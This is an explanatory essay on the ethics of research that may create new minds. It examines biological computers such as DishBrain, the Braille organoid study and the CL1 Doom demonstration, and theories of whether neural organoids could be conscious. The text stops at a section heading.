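# Ethical limits on research that creates new minds, with biological computers as the main case

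## What is a biological computer, and when would it count as a mind?

The main ethical question about research that might create new minds is whether someone may make a mind to find out what it does. For most of history this question was hypothetical, because the only known ways to make a mind were to have a child or breed an animal. Researchers and companies now grow human brain cells on electronic chips and train them on simple tasks. Nobody has shown that these cells feel anything, but the cultures are becoming larger and more complex, and people build some of them mainly to see what will happen.

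A biological computer uses living neurons on an array of electrodes to process signals. It is a useful test case because its human tissue raises the possibility of experience and engineers can choose what to connect that tissue to.

### Terms

Consciousness means having any subjective experience, however faint. Sentience means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being could in principle be conscious without being sentient, for example if it saw colours but none of them felt good or bad to it. Scientists do not use these words consistently. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* avoids "sentience" because some researchers apply it to mere responsiveness and others only to experiences that feel good or bad.

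A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that it can be wronged. A car has no moral status, so someone who scratches a borrowed car wrongs its owner, not the car. Many philosophers hold that sentience is enough for moral status, because a being that can feel pain can be affected for better or worse by how others treat it.

In exploratory research, people try something to see what happens, without a definite hypothesis or application. Connecting neurons to a video game out of interest in the result is exploratory, unlike testing whether a drug calms overactive neurons.

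Here, a system counts as a mind if it is conscious, or if it learns and pursues goals well enough to act on its own. Both criteria matter because a conscious system might suffer, and a system skilled at learning and pursuing goals might do harm even if it feels nothing.

### How a biological computer works

The human neurons in these devices begin as ordinary cells from a donor. The Melbourne company Cortical Labs makes its biological computer, the CL1, using skin or blood samples from adult volunteers, according to HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons Just Learned How To Play*. Technicians reprogram the cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can become almost any tissue. They then turn the stem cells into neurons by using chemical signals or adding one more gene.

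The neurons settle on a multielectrode array, a chip with many tiny electrodes on its surface. Over days or weeks they grow branches, connect to one another and begin to fire. When a neuron fires, it produces a spike, a voltage pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second, and a nearby electrode can detect it. Electrodes can also deliver pulses, and a strong enough pulse makes nearby neurons fire.

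An engineer gives the culture an input by encoding it as electrical stimulation. The position of an object might determine which electrode delivers the pulses, and its distance might determine how many pulses arrive each second. The cells' response depends on the pulses and on the cells' own connections and ongoing activity. Software then counts the spikes at chosen electrodes and converts the counts into an output, such as a letter or a movement.

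In an open loop, the process stops there. In a closed loop, the cells' activity changes the stimulation they receive next. For example, if spikes in one corner of the chip move a cursor, the next pulses depend on where the cursor went. Connections between neurons change with use, so in a closed loop the culture's activity could adjust to its own effects.

Ordinary software can solve much of the problem before the signal reaches the cells or after it leaves them. An encoder may put a problem in a form that is already nearly solved, and a decoder with enough adjustable parameters can compute the answer from almost any signal that still carries the input. To find out what the cells contribute, researchers have to run the same system without them, or with something in their place that cannot learn.

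### Flat cultures, organoids and assembloids

The simplest devices use flat cultures, in which neurons spread over the chip in a thin layer. A neural organoid is a small three-dimensional tissue, grown from human stem cells, that organises itself to resemble part of a developing brain. It contains several types of cell, and its connections run in all directions. An assembloid is two or more organoids joined so that their cells connect and pass signals. For example, one might resemble the cortex and another a deeper region that normally exchanges signals with it.

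Organoids generally lack a working blood supply, so oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from the surrounding fluid, and cells deep inside a large organoid starve. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025) describes the organoids of FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out access to living tissue over the internet. They are about half a millimetre across and stay electrically active for up to about 100 days under good conditions. Joining organoids partly gets around the size limit, since each piece can stay small while the whole grows. A flat culture has no starving core, but it can hold only as many cells as fit on the chip.

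### DishBrain

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment with a biological computer. The researchers, several of whom worked at Cortical Labs, connected flat cultures of neurons to a simplified version of Pong, the 1972 arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They called the system DishBrain.

The team placed about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos, or about a million human cells, on each array. For comparison, a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. The human cells came from two stem cell lines, both made from newborn foreskin tissue. Mouse cultures were ready for testing after about 10 days, and human cultures grown by the team's main method after about 80.

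Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area stimulated the culture to signal where the ball was relative to the paddle. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's position along the paddle's line of movement, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer. Every hundredth of a second, software counted the spikes in two "motor" regions, and the paddle moved up or down depending on which region was more active.

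A dish of neurons has no reason to return a ball, so the team needed feedback that might shape the cells' activity. They based it on the free energy principle, a theory that team member Karl Friston developed. According to this theory, living systems act to reduce surprise, meaning the gap between predicted and actual input. If that is right, a culture should shift away from patterns of activity that lead to unpredictable input. So after a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, pulses of twice the voltage arrived at random sites and times for four seconds. After a pause, the ball then set off again in a random direction.

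The main comparison covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes, 138 of them with human cells and 101 with mouse cells. The rest were controls: arrays that held only nutrient fluid, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a simulation in which random noise drove the paddle. The team compared average rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first five minutes and the remaining fifteen. Only the cultures that received the full game improved, and in the later period they outperformed every control. The human cultures had started out worse than the arrays without cells. In a separate check, human kidney cells, which do not fire, did not improve.

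Kagan and colleagues reported the size of the change mainly through t values, 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. A t value compares an average change with its scatter, and it rises with the number of observations. These values are strong evidence that something changed, but they don't show how well the cultures played. If the test paired the early and late parts of each session, the t values correspond to gains of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. The play was modest in absolute terms, since the team counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The sessions came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures. Repeated sessions with one culture tend to resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence.

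The team then varied the feedback over another 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual burst after a miss. Others received silence instead, and the ball restarted as before. In a "no feedback" condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, with pulses still indicating the ball's position. Only the cultures that received bursts improved significantly over time, although those that received silence ended up ahead of those with no feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to produce improvement.

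Software did comparatively little in DishBrain. The rule that turned spikes into paddle movements had no trained parameters, though it scaled the activity of each motor region toward a common target so that a culture with uneven activity wouldn't drive the paddle to one edge. In an earlier pilot, the control arrays had seemed to perform. The team suspected that the software was counting its own stimulation as neural activity, so they changed it to ignore the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

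The improvement therefore most likely came from changes in the cells, but it is less clear what kind of change. The feedback conditions differed in the amount and pattern of stimulation as well as in whether the stimulation depended on play, so Kagan and colleagues call some of their conclusions tentative. They propose giving cultures stimulation unrelated to the game. If those cultures also improved, repeated stimulation would explain the result just as well as learning from consequences. The improvement also did not reliably last from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start afresh in each session.

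Some commentators thought that even "playing Pong" was too strong a description. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' blog, pointed out that the game was only one way to depict the culture's inputs and outputs, and that the same activity could have been depicted in many other ways. A neuroscientist quoted at the time by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, found the work useful but unsurprising and described the results as simple circuit responses.

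### The dispute over the word "sentience"

The larger argument was about the title. Kagan and colleagues wrote that their cultures could "display intelligent and sentient behavior when embodied in a simulated game-world". They defined sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a definition that leaves out feeling.

Thirty researchers objected in *Neuron*, the journal that had published the experiment. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) disputed the claim that the cultures had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. They also argued that scientists' widespread negative reaction, which came alongside a wave of positive media coverage, was legitimate. The neuroscientists Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the others signed after commenting on drafts.

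Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They denied having tried to oversell the work or create controversy. They described their use of "sentience" as "deflationary" and said it followed the literature on the free energy principle, where everyday terms have narrow technical meanings. In that literature, "surprise" is a quantity from information theory and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They said the final version of their paper clearly defined the term, and that researchers had already counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They conceded that their introduction had left out some earlier work that the critics named, and suggested that future papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard terms.

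The reply shows that the team did not claim the neurons felt anything, but it is less successful at justifying the title. Most readers of a title never reach the definition, and in ethics and animal welfare law "sentience" is the word used for beings whose suffering counts. People who see it used to mean responsiveness may conclude that a dish of neurons can suffer, then dismiss the possibility altogether once they learn what the word meant. Kagan and colleagues agreed with their critics that misunderstandings should not drive the ethical debate, which is a good reason to choose another word, though the choice of word does not affect the measurements.

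### The Braille experiment

Liu and colleagues at the University of Bristol used FinalSpark's organoids to recognise Braille. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 letters at five depths, ten times each, which gave 1,300 recordings. Software divided each recording into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid. It converted the strength, duration, timing and variation of the touch in each region into the number, width, delay and strength of the pulses at that region's electrode. It then counted spikes for half a second. A support vector machine, a standard program that sorts examples into classes, learned to match the counts to letters.

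A single organoid averaged about 61% accuracy, compared with less than 4% for guessing. When the team combined the spike counts from three organoids, accuracy rose to 83%.

When Liu and colleagues gave the same classifier the description of the pulses directly, with no organoid, it reached 82%. The letters were almost as easy to recognise before the signal entered the tissue as after. Three organoids together preserved the information, while a single organoid lost much of it.

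Liu and colleagues think the organoids helped the system cope with noise. After they corrupted half the channels in various ways, the version without organoids scored between 55% and 67%, and the three-organoid version scored between 68% and 83%. The comparison is not quite even, because they corrupted the organoids' spike counts after the organoids had responded to clean pulses, whereas in the other version they corrupted the description of the pulses. Three organoids also supply three versions of every letter, and extra copies protect any signal against noise, whether or not it comes from living tissue.

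The classifier program learned the letters. The organoids received no feedback, so the experiment could not show that the tissue learned. Liu and colleagues say this and present the work as a study of encoding and decoding.

### The Doom demonstration

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game in which the player moves, aims and fires. Sean Cole, an independent programmer, connected the neurons to the game in a week using the company's programming tools. He put the code online with notes on how it works, and the notes are more informative than the video.

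Doom is far more complicated than Pong, and Cole used machine learning for both the culture's input and its output. An encoder turns the state of the game into the frequency and strength of stimulation, and a decoder turns spikes into moves. *PPO training*, part of DOOM Neuron's documentation, describes the method as proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning. The program plays for 2,048 steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and adjusts its parameters slightly to make those actions more likely.

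Such a system might learn to play while the neurons contribute very little. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes Cole's own warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that the conventional software starts to choose the moves. Cole built in ablation modes, which replace the real spikes with random ones or with none, so that others could check whether the neurons were contributing.

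Cole reports in *doom-neuron* that learning disappears with either replacement. He adds that the video used a very simple decoder, in which the choice of move is a linear function of the spikes, and concludes that the CL1 is doing the learning.

The test does not support that much. A decoder that receives random spikes, or none, has no information about the game, so the system would fail whether the cells were learning or only passing a signal along. The encoder is a more plausible alternative source of the learning than the decoder. According to the project's page *Encoder decoder*, the encoder is trained by default, and a comment in the code describes this as necessary for reasonable results, especially with the simpler kind of decoder. A trained encoder could discover which pulses make the culture produce the spikes that lead to a good move. Cole answers that the cells are not a fixed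 relay, because the same stimulation produces different spikes at different points in training. That is surely true of living neurons, but their responses could change even if they were only passing a signal along.

Researchers could run a better test by freezing the encoder and decoder partway through training and checking whether play keeps improving, or by replacing the culture with a simulated network whose connections never change. Until someone publishes such results, DishBrain remains much better evidence of learning in living cells than the Doom video, even though Doom is the harder game.

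### What is on sale and in operation

By October 2026 Cortical Labs was selling the CL1 on its website, along with remote access to its neurons through Cortical Cloud. A unit costs about $35,000 and holds about 200,000 human neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*. That is a fifth of the number in a human DishBrain culture. The company says its life-support system can keep the cells alive for up to six months. FinalSpark offers remote access to organoids. Its platform, as Liu and colleagues describe it, has four arrays with four organoids on each, and users stimulate and record from them with Python code. Customers of either service can run experiments on human neurons without their own laboratory.

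Soon after the Doom video, Cortical Labs announced two small data centres with DayOne, a data-centre developer. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* reported plans for 120 units in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore, starting with a trial of 20 at the National University of Singapore. Stan's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) reported that the partners had switched on those 20 units by 20 August 2026. The state of the Melbourne site is less certain, because the only report that it already runs 120 units comes from a technology news page, Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026).

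Reports differ on how many neurons the Singapore rack contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million, but 20 units of 200,000 neurons each come to 4 million.

The main selling point of biological computers is low energy use. Stan reports that Cortical Labs puts the CL1's power draw at about 25 watts, while the company's chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, has said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator. These claims cannot both be true of the whole unit, since a pocket calculator runs on a tiny fraction of a watt. Liu and colleagues cite roughly 20 watts for an entire human brain, so at 25 watts a CL1 draws slightly more power than a brain with several hundred thousand times as many neurons. Efficiency also depends on how much useful work a device does with the energy, and Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark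 supporting the energy claim.

Cortical Labs also claims more about learning than the published results support. It tells customers that its neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong" and that its systems need little energy or training data to master complex tasks. In the published experiment, researchers designed the inputs, the motor regions and the feedback, and the cultures became somewhat better at one simple task for a few minutes. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* does compare how much training data neural cultures and deep reinforcement learning need, but the comparison concerns DishBrain and Pong, so it does not establish what a CL1 can do with a complex task.

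### When would such a system count as a mind?

A system can qualify as a mind through what it can do. DishBrain showed a small part of the required ability when its activity changed with feedback in a way that improved a score. It did not reliably retain the improvement, and nobody showed that it could apply what it had gained to a second task. Its goal existed only in the rules that the researchers wrote. A stronger case would need learning that lasts for weeks and carries over to new situations, with the encoder and decoder held fixed so that they could not explain the improvement. No published result for a biological computer comes close to that, so present devices pose little danger through anything they might do on their own.

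Game scores are a poor guide to consciousness. Conventional programs play Pong far better than any cell culture, and hardly anyone takes their scores as a sign of feeling. A culture that can't play might still be conscious, because a being can have experiences without any means of acting on them. If living tissue in a dish can support experience, a large assembloid that no one has connected to a game may be more likely to have it than a culture that plays Pong.

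## Could such a system feel anything, and how would anyone know?

Most scientists who work with neural organoids think current ones feel nothing. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report, describes a broad scientific consensus that they lack the biological complexity needed for sentience. According to The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?*, the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research likewise report no evidence so far that any brain organoid senses pain or is conscious.

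No current test could confirm that such a system feels anything. Scientists judge this by comparing the tissue with brains they know to be conscious and by applying conflicting theories of consciousness.

### What present tissue lacks

The mammalian thalamus, deep in the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which sends signals back. Many neuroscientists think consciousness in mammals depends on these connections. Current organoids lack them, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of the November 2025 Asilomar Conference of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California. Organoids that haven't been transplanted into an animal also have no sense organs, no means of acting on the world and no body whose temperature or energy they must regulate.

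Organoids are also immature, resembling the brain at an early stage of development, and grow no more than a few millimetres across. Some have survived for nearly two years, but survival alone doesn't give them the organisation of a two-year-old's brain.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch compares current organoids to brain-dead people, who experts agree are not sentient. Neither has a working brainstem, the part of the brain that joins the spinal cord and helps keep the rest awake. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch (2024) therefore accepts scepticism about sentience in current organoids, but he also sees "troubling early warning signs" that research may create some form of sentience in the near future.

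Engineers could supply several of these missing features. Xiang and colleagues reported in 2019 that thalamic and cortical organoids form two-way connections when fused, so some assembloids include the thalamic tissue that most organoids lack. A biological computer already provides a crude substitute for senses and movement. A list of missing features is good evidence about today's tissue, but researchers have to check it again for each new device.

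### The comparison with removed brain tissue

Surgeons sometimes remove pieces of a patient's brain, for example to treat epilepsy, and researchers can keep some of this tissue alive for experiments. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, point out that these pieces can be much larger than organoids. The pieces also contain mature cells in a mature arrangement, and they may have helped form the patient's memories. Yet people treat them as unconscious and without moral status. Harris and colleagues conclude that worries about consciousness in current organoids are at best premature and distract from better-documented problems, such as the treatment of animals that can clearly suffer.

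Comparing an organoid with a slice of cortex removed from an adult is a good test of consistency. Anyone who worries about the organoid because it contains active human neurons should worry at least as much about the slice. The comparison is weaker evidence that neither feels anything, because the belief that removed tissue is unconscious is mostly an assumption, and researchers have no better test for consciousness in a slice than in an organoid.

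The comparison also weakens as assembloids improve, because their makers are trying to build the kind of links to the thalamus and the rest of the brain that a surgeon cuts when removing a piece.

Harris and colleagues describe the usual kind of argument, that organoids have no body or senses, as "too simplistic" and in need of deeper investigation, and they do not rely on it.

### Croxford and Bayne's case against organoid consciousness

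The philosophers Croxford and Bayne (2024) attempt that investigation in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*. They avoid relying on a single theory, since a recent review counted 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness and none has general support. Instead, they propose two conditions that they think proponents of a wide range of theories would accept.

The first condition is a history of being in a body and interacting with the world. Croxford and Bayne argue that a brain without this history has no genuine chance of supporting consciousness. The many philosophers who think consciousness depends entirely on what happens inside the brain still have to say which kinds of activity produce experience, because brains are also active during seizures and dreamless sleep. Their view may favour organoids less than it seems to, since the only brains known to have the right kind of activity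 grew inside bodies, and their connections strengthened or disappeared according to how those bodies used them.

They compare consciousness with reading. A creature that had never seen a written word could conceivably read, but every actual reader has had long practice with words. They also cite people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have lasting trouble seeing shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults recover normal sight as soon as the cataracts are removed. They don't consider dreams a counterexample, because a dreaming brain has already had years of waking life.

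This argument makes organoid consciousness less likely, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The cataract patients can see after their operations, though badly, so their case shows that early input improves vision, not that experience requires it. Every known conscious brain grew in a body, but until recently so did every other brain. Croxford and Bayne also note that nobody has seen a disembodied brain behave in a way that suggests consciousness, but such a brain has no way to behave. They claim only to have shifted the burden of proof.

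The condition also fits awkwardly with the comparison Harris and colleagues make, because removed tissue does have a history in a body. If that tissue is unconscious, it must be because it lacks something else.

Croxford and Bayne's second condition for consciousness is that a system must represent things. A representation is a state that stands for something else, as a map stands for a town. They argue that a pattern represents something only if a system uses it that way. Seaweed on a beach might form the shape of a word, but it is not a word until someone treats it as one. Similarly, an organoid might produce activity like that in a person's sensory cortex, but the activity would not stand for anything because nothing in the organoid uses it. On this reasoning, people who think consciousness requires representation should worry about consciousness in laptops and self-driving cars before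 organoids.

Both conditions apply only to organoids with no input or output. Croxford and Bayne explicitly exclude organoids connected to robots or computers, as well as animals with organoid implants, and say there may be a strong case for precaution with these. Their argument therefore doesn't settle the matter for biological computers, which are built to have input and output.

Present devices are still very far from life in a body. DishBrain's cultures played only in short sessions and had no body to keep alive. In the Braille experiment, only a classifier program used the organoids' spikes. The case would be much harder if cells ran in a closed loop for months and had to use information about their surroundings to keep their own conditions stable.

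### Reasons for uncertainty

Small size is no longer an easy reason to dismiss the possibility that organoids feel something. According to the Asilomar Conference's report, the largest current organoids have one to two million neurons, comparable to a bee's brain. Some complex organoids have more neurons than a honeybee, and scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient.

If a bee is sentient, the comparison shows that an organoid is not too small to be sentient, but it is little evidence of whether the organoid is. A bee's neurons form circuits that evolved for seeing, smelling, flying and finding the way home, and an organoid has nothing similar. A human DishBrain culture had about as many cells, but that was no reason to think it was like a bee.

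A second reason for uncertainty is that consciousness might exist without any outward sign. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini defined an island of awareness as a stream of experience that receives nothing from the senses or the body and cannot be expressed through movement. They considered organoids, brains kept alive outside the body, and brain hemispheres that surgeons disconnect to treat severe epilepsy but leave in the skull with their blood supply.

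Bayne and Croxford later argued against organoid consciousness, which is compatible with Bayne's earlier position. They allow that a brain might remain an island of awareness for a time after losing contact with the world, but they think it extremely unlikely that tissue which never had such contact would become one.

Some researchers consider it an open question whether existing brain organoids are conscious. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, write that many researchers expect no conscious organoids in the near future, but they cite Niikawa and colleagues for the point that existing ones could already be conscious according to several theories. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, recommend treating organoids as conscious where assuming otherwise might harm them. Researchers could then ask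 what kinds of experiences organoids could have without first settling whether they have any. A 2025 review, *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, argues that neuroscientists and philosophers who dismiss the concern as unscientific are doing so too early.

Croxford and Bayne reply that the most permissive theories allow for consciousness in too many things. Integrated information theory, for instance, allows for it in thermostats, so if one serious theory were enough to justify protecting organoids, it would also justify protecting thermostats. Croxford and Bayne would protect organoids only if the suspicion that they are conscious were based on assumptions that experts broadly share.

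This is a good objection to treating a single theory as decisive, but it doesn't show that the permissive theories are false. Anyone who gives such a theory some chance of being true must also give organoids some chance of being conscious. That chance may be very small, and how much protection it would justify is a separate question.

### What four theories require

*Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) works out what an organoid would need in order to be conscious, according to some leading theories.

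According to integrated information theory, which starts from the structure of experience, a conscious system's parts must affect one another so thoroughly that the whole cannot be reduced to independent pieces. A quantity called phi (Φ) measures this integration, and a system is conscious if its phi is higher than that of the smaller systems inside it and the larger ones around it. The theory also treats consciousness as a matter of degree, so an organoid could have a little. The number of neurons matters less than whether their connections run in both directions.

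According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central workspace makes it available to all of the brain's many specialised systems, such as those for vision, memory and speech. In people, long-range neurons linking the front and the upper back of the cortex broadcast much of this information. An organoid could use different cells, but it would need something that served as a workspace and some specialised systems to receive the broadcast. Owen and colleagues note that a very simple system of only a few units might qualify as conscious under this theory, which would make the theory almost as permissive as its rival.

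According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents or monitors that state. Seeing red would be conscious because the brain also registers that it is seeing red. Supporters disagree about whether this monitoring is more like perception or thought.

The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that the basis of consciousness lies below the cortex, in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem. Structures there combine information about the body's condition and needs with information about its surroundings. Birch and Heather Browning took this to mean that an organoid with a working midbrain would give grounds to suspect it was conscious. Croxford and Bayne think Birch and Browning misread Merker, because midbrain tissue without a body would have no such information to combine.

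No one has tested biological computers against these theories directly. The entries in the table are judgements based on what the devices contain.

| Theory | What it requires | Culture | Assembloid | Closed-loop system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Parts that affect one another enough to form an irreducible whole | Possibly, to a small degree | Possibly, especially if connections between regions run both ways | Depends on the tissue; feedback through a computer probably adds little |
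| Global workspace | Specialised systems and a workspace that broadcasts to all of them | No sign of either | Distinct regions, but no known workspace | Has input and output, but no known workspace |
| Higher-order | Monitoring or representation of the system's own mental states | No sign | No sign | No sign; feedback about a paddle is not monitoring of a mental state |
| Midbrain | Midbrain activity that combines bodily needs with the surroundings | No | Some include midbrain-like tissue, but it has no body to track | Has simulated surroundings, but no bodily needs |

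Only integrated information theory gives much reason to think present tissue might be conscious, partly because it implies that so many other things might be too. The theories also differ on which engineering steps matter. Under integrated information theory, connecting a culture to a game hardly changes the case for consciousness, while joining organoids with two-way connections might change it a good deal. Under the midbrain theory, giving the tissue a body to regulate would matter more than either.

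In an interview with the science magazine Undark (2025), the philosopher Matthew Owen discussed a further dispute about what sort of thing can be conscious. One view is that consciousness is a pattern of brain activity, so an organoid that reproduced the pattern would be conscious. Another is that only a whole subject, such as a person or an animal, can be conscious, which would rule out organoids because they are only parts. Measuring an organoid's activity could not settle which view is right.

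### Oscillations like those of preterm infants

Much of the concern about organoids goes back to *Complex Oscillatory Waves Emerging from Cortical Organoids Model Early Human Brain Network Development* (Trujillo et al., 2019). The researchers grew cortex-like organoids from induced pluripotent stem cells and recorded their electrical activity over about ten months. With no outside stimulation, the organoids developed regular oscillations, in which many neurons became active together and then fell quiet. The pattern later became more varied.

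The team compared this activity with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from 39 infants born early, aged 24 to 38 weeks from their estimated date of conception. EEG picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Very young brains show long quiet periods broken by large bursts of synchronised activity, and the older organoids showed something similar. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to estimate an infant's age from features of the EEG. Given the same kinds of features from organoids, the model could estimate how long they had been growing.

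The result suggests that some early brain rhythms can develop on schedule in neurons without a body or senses. That weakens the claim that organoids can't organise themselves at all without outside input. But the model's age estimates don't show whether an organoid has experiences, because they rely on a limited set of features that two systems can share while differing in almost everything else.

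Croxford and Bayne also question whether the bursts have anything to do with consciousness in infants. The bursts may instead prepare the brain for later mental life. The organoids were a simple kind that resembled only cortex, and the same pattern in more complex tissue might be stronger evidence of consciousness. Even a perfect match with a preterm infant would not settle whether an organoid is conscious, because scientists do not know when consciousness begins in human development.

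### A pathway that carries pain signals

Kim and colleagues raised a more specific concern in 2025 with *Human Assembloid Model of the Ascending Neural Sensory Pathway*. They joined four organoids to model the route by which signals about pain and touch travel from the body to the brain. The first contained sensory neurons, which detect harmful stimuli. The others resembled the spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, in the order a signal reaches them.

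The researchers checked that the neurons had connected from one region to the next. They then applied a chemical that causes pain in people and saw a coordinated response across the assembloid. They also altered a sodium channel, a protein that helps sensory neurons fire. People born without this channel cannot feel pain, and people with an overactive version can suffer extreme pain. Removing the channel disrupted the coordination between the four parts, and a variant linked to extreme pain made their activity excessively synchronised.

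In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu note that the brain has no pain receptors, so a brain organoid might be unable to feel pain. This reassurance does not apply to an assembloid with sensory neurons, because it has cells that detect harmful stimuli. Koplin and Savulescu also point out that suffering is broader than pain, and that a conscious organoid might suffer from a lack of sensation.

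The experiment still does not show that the assembloid felt anything. Detecting and transmitting signals about harm is called nociception, and it can occur without pain, for example during surgery under general anaesthesia. When people feel brief pain, the active brain regions typically include the sensory cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. The assembloid contained at most a rough counterpart of the sensory cortex.

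The more closely such a model resembles the whole human pain system, the more useful it is for testing painkillers. Researchers therefore have a medical reason to add the regions whose absence now makes pain unlikely. Neither Kim's experiment nor Trujillo's shows how many regions could be added before pain stopped being unlikely.

### The testing problem

People usually infer what others feel from their speech and behavior, but an organoid on its own has neither. Doctors face a similar difficulty with some brain-injured patients who cannot respond, and they have developed tests that look for consciousness in brain activity. In one, they ask the patient to imagine a scene and watch for the matching activity. Another measures the brain's response to an unexpected sound in a sequence. Organoids cannot understand instructions, and most cannot hear. Owen and colleagues point out that organoids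 also have no history of speech and purposeful action to show that they were ever conscious.

The perturbational complexity index, which Massimini and colleagues developed, seems more promising because it doesn't require the patient to cooperate or have working senses. A magnetic pulse disturbs the patient's cortex, and EEG records how the disturbance spreads. The response tends to be widespread and varied in a conscious brain, and local or uniform in an unconscious one. Researchers have started to adapt the method to cortical cultures, where electrodes can deliver the pulse and record the response.

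The score is hard to interpret in organoids. Researchers know which values indicate consciousness in people because they have compared them with people's reports and behaviour, but they have no such comparison for organoids. A value that separates waking from sleeping adults may mean nothing in tissue with a different structure. Testing whether an anaesthetic lowers the score would help only a little, since anaesthetics also reduce neuronal activity in tissue that nobody believes to be conscious.

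The behaviour of a closed-loop system does not settle whether it feels anything, because researchers choose the behaviour and train the system to produce it. If a culture learns to avoid a certain kind of stimulation, the training is enough to explain why, whether or not the stimulation feels bad. The choice of output can also mislead observers. An engineer could connect the spikes that move a paddle to a loudspeaker that plays a scream, without changing the state of the cells.

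Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, who led the DishBrain experiment, has worked with Earp and other colleagues on how to detect agency, the capacity to act on one's own account. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), they argue that systems with the same outward behaviour can work very differently inside. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature without considering any alternative. They also discuss blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing. They propose checking whether a system's own activity changes the rules by which it processes information. They offer this as a necessary condition for agency, not as a test of feeling, and a system could meet it without having any experiences.

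Untrained behaviour would be better evidence of sentience than trained behaviour. Researchers who study pain in animals look for responses such as tending a wound, or giving up food to avoid a harmful stimulus but accepting the harm when the food is good enough. If a biological computer made such flexible trade-offs without being rewarded for them or helped by its software, they would be much harder to dismiss. Current devices have so few ways to act that they could hardly show such behaviour even if they were sentient, so its absence is only weak evidence that they are not.

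## How much can curiosity justify?

Someone who builds a biological computer without knowing whether it can feel needs a reason that would justify building it even if it can. In medical work, that reason is the hoped-for treatment. Exploratory work has no such aim, so its defenders argue more generally that knowledge is good in itself, that undirected research brings benefits nobody could have planned, and that people have a right to inquire freely. Their usual examples come from physics and mathematics, where the thing under study cannot suffer.

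### Knowledge as a good in itself

Most people would rather know how old the universe is than not know, even though the answer will never help them do anything. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher calls those who take this thought furthest the "scientific faithful". They think the value of understanding nature usually outweighs practical concerns. One of their examples is the superconducting supercollider, a particle accelerator that American physicists wanted to build to find the Higgs boson. They think Congress was short-sighted when it eventually refused to pay for the project, because a clearer picture of matter would have been worth having even if nobody ever found a use for it.

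Kitcher, a philosopher of science, doubts that knowledge has this overriding value. He argues that a truth's significance depends on people's interests, including the practical interests of earlier generations. Nobody needs to know, for example, how many hairs each dog in Melbourne has. A researcher who appeals to knowledge for its own sake therefore has to explain why this particular knowledge is worth having.

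Some knowledge about minds would easily be valuable enough to justify the research. An experiment that showed how cells without feelings form something that feels would answer one of the oldest questions in philosophy. Showing that neurons can play another video game would add much less.

Even very valuable knowledge doesn't justify every way of getting it. Kitcher gives the example of breeding "pure lines" of children and raising them in carefully controlled environments, which could teach scientists a great deal about nature and nurture. He calls this morally monstrous however great the intellectual benefits, and he expects those with faith in science to agree. The example is unusually close to the creation of minds, because scientists would be making new people in order to learn from them. The objection is about what would happen to the children, so it would also apply to an assembloid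 that could suffer, though with less force if its experiences were faint or brief.

### Benefits that nobody planned

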